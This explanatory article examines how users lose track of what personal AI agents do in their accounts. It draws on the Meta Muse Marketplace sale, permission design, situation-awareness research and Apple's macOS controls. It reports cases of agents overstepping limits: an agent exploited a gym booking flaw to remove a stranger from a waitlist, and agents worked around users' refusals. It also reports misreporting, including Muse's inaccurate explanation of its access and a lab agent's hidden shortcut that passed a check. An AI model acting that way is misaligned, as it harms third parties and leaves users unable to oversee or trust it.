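# Users losing track of what AI agents have done on their behalf

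## How personal AI agents act across a user's accounts

An AI agent pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools and online accounts, without a person directing each step. A personal agent does this in a single user's accounts, where it may answer mail, buy goods, book travel or change files. Several large companies released personal agents to the public in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Because these agents work while the user is elsewhere, the user may not know what an agent has sent, bought or promised in their name, or which permission it relied on. A small private sale in September 2026 is a well-documented example.

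### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. As an experiment, he let Muse, a personal agent Meta had launched that month, handle his listings for the day. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots Robb posted. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer a pickup location, and the buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 p.m. He reached Robb's building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account sent an automatic reply: "Yep I'm here!" Robb was not available and did not know anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating.

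Muse then sent the buyer an apology, again from Robb's account. It messaged Robb about the failed pickup only afterwards, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* from the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and complained publicly that Muse had given out his address and accepted a lowball price.

David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, gave Meta's first public response. He wrote that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in earlier reports of the same sort Meta had always found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed this, saying Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Nobody outside Meta could settle the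 matter that day, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, rightly left open whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used a permission Robb had already given.

SMARTmania reported that Robb went through the records with Meta's team and found that he had given permission during set-up. Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent consent to send messages to interested buyers, and he had picked "Allow Always". From then on, the agent could send messages based on a template that contained the pickup address Robb had typed in. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report from October, gives the same explanation. Robb had thought that Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever he had clicked at the start.

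Both accounts of how this happened come from Robb, and there is little documentation from Meta. The company said its review found no breach of the privacy rules in force, and Robb says it promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly. A second error, involving another item, is harder to attribute to a misunderstood setting. Muse appears to have suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept 100 dollars less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press but did not comment further. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider turning it back on. The buyer reconciled with him and returned to buy something else.

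When a user chooses "Allow Always", the agent can take later actions without asking again. Robb thought he had given permission to send messages, and he saw closing a deal as a separate matter. But in a chat, accepting an offer or giving an address is also sending a message. What a permission technically allows can therefore differ from what the user meant by it, even when no one breaks a rule.

### The loop of model, tool call and result

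An agent is built around a large language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. The model only produces text, and other software, called the harness, turns that text into actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the harness as one layer of an agent, alongside the model, its guardrails and the tools, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

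To start a task, the harness gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, each with a short description and the inputs it needs. The model produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as "send message" with a recipient and the message text. The harness reads the call, checks whether the agent is allowed to make it, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Then it runs the model again on the longer input. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model produces an answer without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit and stops.

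In this arrangement, the model acts on accounts only through the harness. Because the harness carries out every call, it can keep an exact list of the calls, regardless of what the model later writes about them.

In Muse, a separate agent named Sentinel checks permissions between the call and its execution. Muse can suggest an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The technology site SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy already authorizes whatever is about to leave the user's machine. A standing permission is such a policy. Meta's design therefore suggests what probably happened on the evening of Robb's keyboard sale. The buyer asks where to come, the agent writes a message with the address, Sentinel finds a policy that covers messages to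 Marketplace buyers, and the message is sent without Robb being asked.

This is compatible with the promise in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email, because Robb had already given an answer that covered all later messages.

Some of the messages may not have involved a new decision by the model. In its report to Robb, Muse called the 9:27 message an auto-reply and recommended changing the automatic replies so that they would no longer include an unconfirmed claim that he was home. This suggests that an incoming message triggered a prepared response, with no check on whether it was true.

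### Connectors and access tokens

An agent acts in a user's account through a connector, which is software that links the agent to one service, such as a mail provider or a calendar. Connectors usually follow a standard called OAuth 2.0. The user clicks "connect" and is taken to the service's own sign-in page, which lists the access that the agent's maker is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, a long string of characters that allows only that access. The harness sends the token with each request, so the agent does not need the user's password.

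Access tokens often expire within hours, but the service commonly also issues a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. The connection then lasts, even if the user closes the app, until the user revokes it or the service ends it, which may be months later.

Where no connector exists, an agent can work through a web browser with the user's ordinary login. Meta says that Muse can use passwords kept in secure storage without seeing them, and that a Stripe service generates a single-use card number for payments. These measures protect passwords and card details but don't limit what the agent does inside an account, which depends on its permissions. Muse users can, for example, let it read their mail but not send any, and Axios reported that they can also limit a permission to a particular task or service.

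The apps Muse needs to do its work include email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" and said the risk depends on what access the user gives. She also pointed out that an agent that reads a user's inbox reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

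Revoking an agent's token blocks future access, but the user cannot take back what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto gave the Los Angeles Times the example of a credit card account, where an agent can read the whole transaction history within seconds of gaining access.

### Always-on operation and subagents

An always-on agent runs on a computer in the cloud and, unlike an ordinary chatbot, can start working without its user writing to it. Events can start it, such as a new message, a set time, or a change on a web page it is watching. According to Meta, closing the app does not stop Muse, which contacts the user again if there is news or if an action requires their permission. Each event starts another run of the loop, using the tokens and standing permissions already in place. In Robb's case, a choice made during set-up governed messages that went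 out late in the evening, when he was not looking.

For longer tasks, the harness may let the model start subagents, which are additional runs of a model, each with its own instruction and loop. One might compare flights while another reads the user's calendar. A subagent typically returns a summary without the full series of calls behind it. The main agent then writes its report to the user partly from these summaries, so an error or omission in one can pass into the report unnoticed.

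Humans may do some of the agent's work. Constantin reported that Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse, and a harness can't record what a person says on the phone word for word, as it can a tool call.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Muse began rolling out in the United States in September 2026, on phones and on the web. It is free for most uses, and people can also message it in WhatsApp. The Associated Press reported that downloads have "skyrocketed" but did not give a number. OpenAI has released always-on agents called dots, which run on their own cloud computers, as Muse does. They work with ChatGPT and with the workplace platforms Slack and Microsoft Teams. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, entered beta testing in August, and Robb has been trying it since his experience with Muse. Sood notes that the older assistants Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude can increasingly connect to a user's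 apps and act in them.

Other companies have begun to restrict what these agents can reach. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. Apple announced on October 2 that it would add controls to its Mac operating system, because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' full knowledge and understanding.

### The records one task leaves

A user can find out what an agent did by checking several records, which different parties write at different times. The table shows how each record applies to the keyboard sale.

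| Record | Who writes it | In the keyboard sale |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user | Robb's request that Muse handle his listings |
| Stated plan | The model, before it acts | Meta says that Muse's audit trail includes planned actions |
| Action log | The harness, as it carries out each call | Meta advertises a complete audit trail; Robb went through records with Meta's team afterwards |
| Self-report | The model, after it has acted | Muse's late-night message about the failed pickup |
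| Other party's record | The person or company at the other end, or the service between them | The Marketplace thread with the buyer, and his negative rating |

In normal use, people see the first and fourth of these because both appear in the conversation with the agent. They have to open the log and read through it themselves. They may be able to check the other party's record, as with a sent message, or it may be in a shop's order system that they cannot access.

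Robb learned of the visit from the self-report. The address and appointment were already in the thread with the buyer on his own Marketplace account, but he had handed that inbox to Muse so that he would not have to read it.

The self-report gave the times of the buyer's arrival and departure and described the false reply as a mistake that had made the no-show worse. But the passages quoted in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* and by other outlets do not mention the standing permission. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* noted at the time that the screenshots could not show why Muse had released the address, and that finding out would take a log or an explanation from Meta. Robb learned why once he and the company looked at the records together.

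An agent's explanation of how it works can also be wrong. When the journalist Jason Aten asked Muse how it had got the content of his private messages, it answered that it was syncing notifications from his device. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reported that Singleton called that explanation inaccurate. Meta maintained that the access Aten described was impossible without permissions that he says he never gave.

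## What a user must know to be informed

An informed user knows what the agent is allowed to do, what it has done, and what will happen as a result. On the evening of the keyboard sale, Matt Robb did not know how much he had permitted Muse to do, what it had agreed to in his name, or that a stranger was on his way because of that agreement.

The timing matters too. Before a task starts, a user who knows what the agent may do can narrow its permissions or do the task themselves. While the agent is working, they can still stop or redirect it. Afterwards, they can only deal with the results. If Robb had heard about the appointment an hour beforehand, he could have met the buyer or called off the sale.

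*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, 2024) lists five things a user needs to know from an agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it had side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. Separating side effects from the goal is useful because a report of success, such as "I sold your keyboard", may be true and still omit the side effect that matters most to the user.

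They also list what users must convey to agents, such as goals and preferences. An agent may misread or ignore a stated preference, as Muse apparently did with Robb's minimum price, so the user also needs a way to check how the agent understood them. The researchers drew the list from their experience of building agents and from earlier literature. They did not measure how much users know.

### Access, trust and control

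A user can have access to information without being informed, as Robb did with the buyer's messages. Often the record is also too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system in which five agents divide up a task. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the record was 7,230 words long. A user could open all of it and still not know how the system reached its answer.

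A user may be right to trust an agent and still be uninformed. Trust is an expectation that the agent will do the job well, and a user can have it while knowing almost nothing about what the agent did. Trust can even leave users knowing less. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent and miss the rare failure.

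Control is the ability to limit, redirect or stop the agent. Passi and Singh examined how it relates to knowledge through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They describe effective oversight as having four components:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails
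- observation of its actions and intermediate steps, in a form the user can interpret
- control over its tools, data and permitted actions
- intervention in time to pause, correct or reverse its work

Intervention depends on the other components, because a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders emphasized intervention most, gave some attention to control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

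### Situation awareness

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, uses the more precise term "situation awareness" for what an informed operator has. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed the standard account of it with pilots and other operators of complex systems in mind. Her account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

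Suppose a tenant has an agent that manages her email. At the level of perception, she knows the agent replied to her landlord this morning. At the level of understanding, she realizes its friendly "that works for me" accepted a new lease at a higher rent. At the level of anticipation, she expects a contract by Friday and knows she must write before then to back out. A list of sent messages would give her only perception. A notification that the agent had "replied to 14 messages" would not give her even that, because it leaves out the landlord. Researchers have instruments that test each level separately.

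### The out-of-the-loop problem

People tend to lose situation awareness when a machine takes over their work. If the machine then fails and they have to step in, they do the work more slowly or less well than people who had been doing it all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how automation affects situation awareness in 1995, using a navigation task. An expert system, an older kind of AI program that recommends decisions in a narrow field, took over varying amounts of the decision-making and later failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people watching a machine decide don't have to work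 through the information as they would if they made the decision themselves.

Endsley and David Kaber followed this up in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people worked on a continuously changing simulated control task, with the work split between person and computer in different ways. The researchers staged several failures of the automation. People recovered less well from these failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions, which is also what a user hands to an agent.

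The participants in these experiments were sitting at the task when the automation failed, and the failure showed them that they had to take over. A personal agent's user may be asleep or at work. The agent may also give no sign of failure, as when Muse kept sending fluent messages to the buyer. The problem is therefore probably worse for these users, but this is an inference, because the experiments used simulated control tasks and did not test agents that manage an inbox.

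### Whether informed delegation defeats itself

If people lose awareness by handing over work, delegating while staying informed may look impossible. An agent is useful because its user need not attend to the work, so if being informed requires attending to every action, a user who stays informed gains nothing from the agent. Passi and Singh describe the same tension in practice. They write that agents lose much of their value if users must review every action, but that users who see too little of what agents do oversee them in name only.

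The claim about usefulness is somewhat too strong, because checking work is often quicker than doing it. A user might need five minutes to review a travel plan that would have taken an evening to put together. But reading a two-line reply takes about as long as writing one, and much of a personal agent's work is small tasks like that.

The larger weakness is the claim that an informed user must attend to every action. People have long delegated work to other people without watching each step, and agency law has a standard for what they must be told. Section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law on people who act for others, requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on certain facts that they know or should know. These are facts that the agent has reason to know the principal, the person they act for, would want,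 and facts that are material to the agent's duties. The principal can change this duty by instruction, and it doesn't cover facts that the agent can't share without violating a superior duty to someone else. A principal must also generally know the material facts to ratify an unauthorized act, which means accepting it afterward.

Someone who sells a house for a client has to pass on a serious offer but doesn't have to recount every phone call. By the same standard, the tenant's AI agent can archive sixty newsletters without mentioning them, but it should tell her about the lease in a separate sentence. She can stay informed by reading a handful of facts a day. Software is not a legal person and has no such duty to her, but the standard still describes what she needs to know.

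It also helps explain what went wrong with "Allow Always". Robb agreed not to be asked beforehand, but he never said he didn't want to know what Muse had agreed with buyers. Permission to act without asking is different from permission to act without reporting, even if one button seems to cover both.

Passi and Singh reach a similar standard from a design perspective, calling for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive". In one of their examples, Ryo, the lead researcher on the laboratory's project, checks an analysis of how fruit flies move their legs by looking at a plot with one line for each front leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, he knows within seconds that something went wrong earlier in the analysis, without reading the agent's code.

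The check misses some errors. The programming language Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible plot.

### Who decides what is material

The main objection to relying on materiality is that the agent writing the report often chooses which facts reach the user. It may lack information on what this particular user cares about. Worse, the mistake that led to a bad action can also lead the agent to leave that action out of the report. If the agent treats accepting a low offer as a routine reply, it has no reason to mention the acceptance.

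In another case from the biology laboratory, the team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range and the agent passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had done the work.

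A scientist would need to know about the shortcut, but nothing in the result revealed it. Asking the agent to explain itself would not have been a reliable way to find out, since Passi and Singh note that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. This is a single episode at a laboratory whose staff test agents professionally, so it does not show how often such omissions happen, but it does show that experts can miss one when they look only at the output.

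A human agent has reasons to mention a doubtful fact, because a client who finds out later can sue or take their business elsewhere. An AI agent has nothing comparable at stake, but its maker can have the harness report certain actions every time, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, instead of leaving those decisions to the model. These rules work well when the type of action determines its importance, but less well for messages, whose importance depends on their content. "Yes, it's still available" and "come to this address at eight" are both messages to a buyer, and a notification for each would have made the one Robb needed to see easy to miss.

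No single threshold suits everyone. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed records of each action, while a novice may be better served by alerts and simple summaries. Users can specify some of this in advance, but that also takes effort. The biology team debated how much of the method to put into its instructions, because short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions and long ones risked doing the important thinking for it.

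The argument that informed delegation defeats itself therefore fails as stated, because a user can be informed without following every action. They still have to spend some attention checking whether the selection is good, for example by occasionally comparing a report with the log. This reduces the benefit of using the agent but does not eliminate it.

### The gym booking

An agent can report the most important fact promptly and still leave its user unable to do anything about it. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew, who had asked his agent to book a popular gym class. He was using OpenClaw, open-source agent software, with Anthropic's model Claude. Within minutes, according to The Indian Express, the agent told him it had found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked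 whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed the person in first place and that Andrew was now third.

The agent's messages appear in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The booking software did not check that the person cancelling a reservation was the one who held it, and the agent had tested this by removing a real member from a waiting list. Its user, Andrew, told it to undo the change. It replied on WhatsApp at 8:48 p.m. that it could not, because the software did check identity when someone joined a waiting list, so the member would have to rejoin at the back. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent also apologized and promised not to touch anyone else's place.

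Accounts differ on whether the agent removed the member before or after Andrew asked about the waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), The Indian Express and Tom's Hardware put the removal after his question, while The Next Web puts it before. If The Next Web is right, he may have found out only because he happened to ask.

Either way, Andrew soon knew what the agent had done, how it had done it, and what this meant for him and the other member. He had all three levels of situation awareness but still could not put the member back. The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described the removal as something the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse (ASD, 2026).

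Andrew needed to know beforehand that the agent could cancel other people's bookings. No permission screen would have listed this ability, because it came from a flaw in the gym's software, but the agent could have told him that it was about to try cancelling a stranger's place. The security researcher Florian Roth, cited by The Next Web, objected that Andrew had asked to move to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so. If his request was that ambiguous, asking him before the cancellation would have settled what he meant. When an action cannot be undone, the user needs to know that the agent is about to take it, because even a prompt and honest report afterwards comes too late.

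ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially when those actions may affect other people. Keeping to low-risk tasks would not have helped much here, since booking a gym class looks like one.

Andrew did make some use of what he knew. He had the agent draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw, then approved the draft. The member who lost first place had the most reason to want the facts, but the agent reported only to Andrew. Nobody appears to have contacted the member.

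## What the agent is permitted to do and what the user believes it may do

An agent's granted scope is everything its permissions let it do. Its intended scope is what the user meant it to do, which is usually narrower and seldom spelled out. Robb's keyboard sale went wrong because the agent did something within its granted scope but outside its intended scope.

A user's mental model of an agent, meaning what they believe it can reach and how it will behave, may not match the scope they granted. Users rely on this model to decide what to connect and what to check, and it can stay wrong for a long time before anything reveals the error. The research workshop *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a .gitignore. That list only tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out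 of its records. If the agent reads those files, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

### One errand, a month later

Suppose Maria wants her agent to buy her brother a birthday present and have it delivered on a day when she is home. She connects her mail so the agent can find a message in which her brother mentioned a coffee grinder he liked. The mail provider's sign-in page lists permission to read and send mail for the whole account, because the connector requests the same access from every user for every task. She agrees. She then connects her calendar, so the agent can find a free day, and her online shop account, which holds her card and two delivery addresses.

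Before the agent asks the seller about delivery, Maria sees a permission prompt with the options "once" and "always". She picks "always" to avoid another interruption. The grinder arrives on Thursday, and she stops thinking about it.

Nothing in this sequence ends the permissions. The harness still holds refresh tokens for all three accounts, and the "always" permission still applies to messages to sellers.

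| Access | What the agent can do a month later | What Maria would probably say |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read every message in the account, old and new, and send mail as her | It looked up the message about the grinder |
| Calendar | See and change all her appointments, including those she shares with other people | It checked which day I was home |
| Shop | See her past orders and both addresses, and order with her saved card | It bought the grinder |
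| "Always" | Write to any seller without asking | It asked one seller about delivery |
| All of it together | Tell a stranger where she lives and when she is out | She has probably never considered it |

The right-hand column is a guess, but a plausible one, because each answer accurately describes what the agent did, and Maria has no experience of what it could do but didn't.

The agent may never use most of its access, but it keeps running and can misread what the user wants. Someone else could also steer it through prompt injection, by planting text in a message or web page that tricks the agent into harmful actions.

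### How granted scope outgrows the errand

Services and operating systems usually divide permissions by account, app or type of data rather than by task, so a user who wants an agent to do one errand has to grant it broader access than the errand needs. In August 2026, OpenAI released an optional feature that lets ChatGPT's Mac app read and send text messages. *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026) reports that the feature requires a Mac setting called Full Disk Access, so a user who wants help with texts must also give the app access to their system files, mail and browsing history.

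Standing permissions extend the grant to later tasks. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that access may stay valid across sessions and be used for operations the user does not anticipate. Users of OpenClaw, the software behind the gym booking, seem to recognize the risk. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of their posts, found that they worried more about access than about harm they had already suffered, and that they set this access when they installed the agent, not during a task. Users know least about the later tasks at installation.

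Permissions can together let an agent do something that none of them allows alone. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said that Muse can read a Mac user's messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. A user may turn these on weeks apart and for different reasons. In Maria's case, the mail and calendar providers' sign-in pages each describe access to that provider's own service, and neither company is in a position to warn her about what an agent could do with both.

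A subagent can also use the accounts that the user connected for the main agent, unless the agent's maker has set narrower limits. If Maria's agent hands the search for the grinder to a subagent, that subagent reads her mail under the permission she gave the main agent with one click, following an instruction she never saw.

Some of an agent's scope also comes from default settings. One OpenClaw user claimed in a post that the standard configuration left the agent's administration page open to anyone who found the computer's internet address. If that is right, the user would not have seen a prompt about this access, because they never had to choose it.

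### What software practitioners understand

The most detailed evidence on how people understand these limits comes from the software industry. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Another 115 practitioners completed a survey based on the recurring findings. Eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

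Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agent's behavior only partly or not at all, while 73 percent of survey respondents said they understood it fully. The researchers point out that people tend to overestimate their understanding of a topic, and an interviewer's follow-up questions may reveal gaps that a multiple-choice question misses. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. In the same survey, 62.6 percent of respondents doubted whether agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take, so at least a third of the sample reported both full understanding and such doubts.

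Practitioners mostly knew what they could observe, such as changed files, logs and the agent's displayed reasoning. They were less sure how the agent decided when to ask permission or what happened to their data. One interviewee said you "can't really perceive" what subagents are doing or what instructions they use.

Two interviewees described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but went beyond what the user wanted. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. The other found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the document that introduces a project. A permission check would not have caught either case, because both agents had permission for what they did.

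Refusing a request did not always make the limit clear either. A third interviewee, who was debugging with Codex, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents commonly work around obstacles, and users often welcome this. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and refusing any approach that needs the password.

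These practitioners preferred to grant narrow access. Nearly all of them (98.1 percent) were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3 percent were more willing when the access had clear bounds. More than half (58.9 percent) said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which consumer agents commonly need for everyday tasks. The contrast is only suggestive, because the respondents were thinking of assistants for software work, which usually don't need access to email.

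Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not watch participants work or compare their beliefs with their settings. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and these volunteers may have stronger views on permissions than most people. The cases of overreach are therefore evidence that the gap between granted and intended scope occurs in practice, but they don't establish how common it is.

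### The few studies of ordinary consumers

There is much less research on people who use agents for mail and shopping. The closest study is Wu, Yang and colleagues' *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which asked people to imagine training a future personal assistant and decide what data it could share with which apps. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or be asked again next time. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a later paper that reuses the data, reports a sample of 203 people in the United States. Participants' preferences differed widely, and the same person would share their location with an app for one purpose but not for another.

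This is a reason to doubt that any single default can match what users intend. But the study measured what people would want from an imaginary assistant, not whether they knew what a real one could do.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people who had never used an agent. They built their mental models from outcomes rather than from clear cues in the software, and some did not understand when or why they had to take over from the agent. Learning from outcomes works badly for permissions, because a permission that the agent has not used produces no outcome. Maria saw a grinder arrive, but nothing showed her that the agent could also cancel her appointments.

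Researchers don't seem to have asked ordinary users to list what their agents can do and then checked the lists against the permissions in force. For now, the belief that consumers underestimate what they have allowed their agents to do rests on cases like Robb's, practitioners' accounts and reasoning about how permissions work.

### Permission settings in research and in commercial agents

Even a user with an accurate mental model needs settings that match it. In a July 2026 review, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. The commercial agents were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser.

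The proposed systems have three main aims. Some are meant to save the user work, for example by accepting rules in everyday language or predicting them from the request. Some express the rules in a precise formal language. Others aim for deterministic enforcement, in which a fixed check or the user's decision, rather than an AI model's judgment, determines whether an action is allowed. Every proposal addresses at least one aim, but none fully achieves all three. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, a serious omission if standing permissions are part of the problem.

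To test the commercial agents, Michael and Roesner set up fresh accounts, granted access to a test mailbox or folder, gave the agents tasks under each setting and then tried to revoke the access. Most of the agents relied on frequent prompts. When an agent did not, users often had little idea what governed its actions.

The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log marked the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely.

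In Claude Cowork, a user who had let the agent read or delete files in a folder could not take the permission back within the app. New sessions started without it, but an old session remained in the history and regained its access when the user reopened it. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without approval, which ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required for the same kind of access.

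Codex did better on one point because it had a visible switch for automatic review by a model that was off by default. But when a user turned the switch on, automatic review applied to every tool in the session.

These observations cover closed products over a few weeks, and the companies may have changed the products since. Michael and Roesner also credit the commercial agents with letting users adjust permissions over time more often than the research proposals do. But their findings suggest that failing to read the settings isn't the only reason users are mistaken, because someone who had read every label in the Claude chatbot would still have been wrong about drafts.

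### Narrowing the scope itself

The most direct remedy is to grant access by task rather than by account. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to one email. The agent should start with access to that message and its thread and permission to send the reply, and it should need explicit approval for anything more. Maria's agent would start with access to her brother's message and one week of the calendar, and permission to make one purchase.

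Somebody has to work out what access a task requires before it starts, which is difficult. Maria may not remember which message mentioned the grinder, so the agent has to search for it, and a search can touch the whole mailbox. A model that predicts the necessary access can guess wrong. If its guess is too narrow, the user faces more permission prompts and grows tired of them, and if it is too wide, the agent again has more access than the task needs.

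Users could write the rules themselves, but an early test was discouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving their inbox, calendar and travel plans. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer that referred uncertain cases to them, and some set standing rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who could set rules mostly chose "ask", which left the decision until the assistant was about to act.

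Expiring permissions require less foresight from the user. If Maria's grants had ended after a week, her agent would have had none left a month later. However, users would have to keep renewing access for recurring work, such as watching for a price drop or sorting mail every morning. A reasonable compromise might be to let access lapse when the agent has not used it for some time, though this would not help if the agent uses a permission daily in ways the user never intended.

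Apple has tried several remedies in the operating system. In October, it announced that Mac users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action". The details came in mid-November with a test version of macOS 27.3.

*macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) describes how Apple split one permission in two. Previously, a single switch let an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Now Accessibility is for assistive technologies, and System & App Protection Override is for tools that automate other apps. Under the second, a user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages. Users can also require an app to ask every time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

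The default button for Full Disk Access is now "Choose Folders". A user who insists on the whole disk has to click a red OK button for each type of data, then turn on the access, then enter a password, according to the Mac developer Michael Tsai in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026).

The new screens state consequences in plain words. The list for the override setting includes "Browse As You on Websites" and "Monitor Everything You Do", as Tsai notes in a companion post, *System & App Protection Override* (2026). These labels are far more informative than the switch's old name, "Device Control and Data Access". But the list describes the most an app could do, and it is much the same for a careful tool and a careless one. Tsai found the labels confusing because several settings use "control" in different senses. He also noticed that an app with permission to control other apps can indirectly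 reach some of their data without Full Disk Access.

Developers have objected that the controls are still too coarse. An app cannot tell the system which folders it needs, so it has to send the user to the settings with instructions. Apple advises users who are unsure what to choose to contact the developer. There is no read-only option. The German site ifun.de adds in *macOS 27.3* that a file-search tool may need only the locations of files but has to request access to their contents, and that some developers want permissions that expire automatically.

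Others welcomed the change. The Apple commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, thought it gave users more control over their Macs. But some early testers disliked the permanent indicator, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), and one called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved. Within a day of the release, ifun.de reported on commands that switch off the new warnings and the indicator.

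These controls cover only what happens on the Mac. An agent that runs in the cloud and reads mail through a connector does not need access to the user's disk, so the controls would not affect Maria's permissions. Apps that already have Full Disk Access keep it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, and users have to review those older grants themselves. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September will not see the new screens unless they remove the permission and grant it again.

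## Approval prompts that users accept without reading

A permission prompt is often a user's last chance to notice that an agent has been granted a wider scope than they intended. The harness pauses before a tool call and asks the user to allow or refuse that one call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found such prompts in 15.

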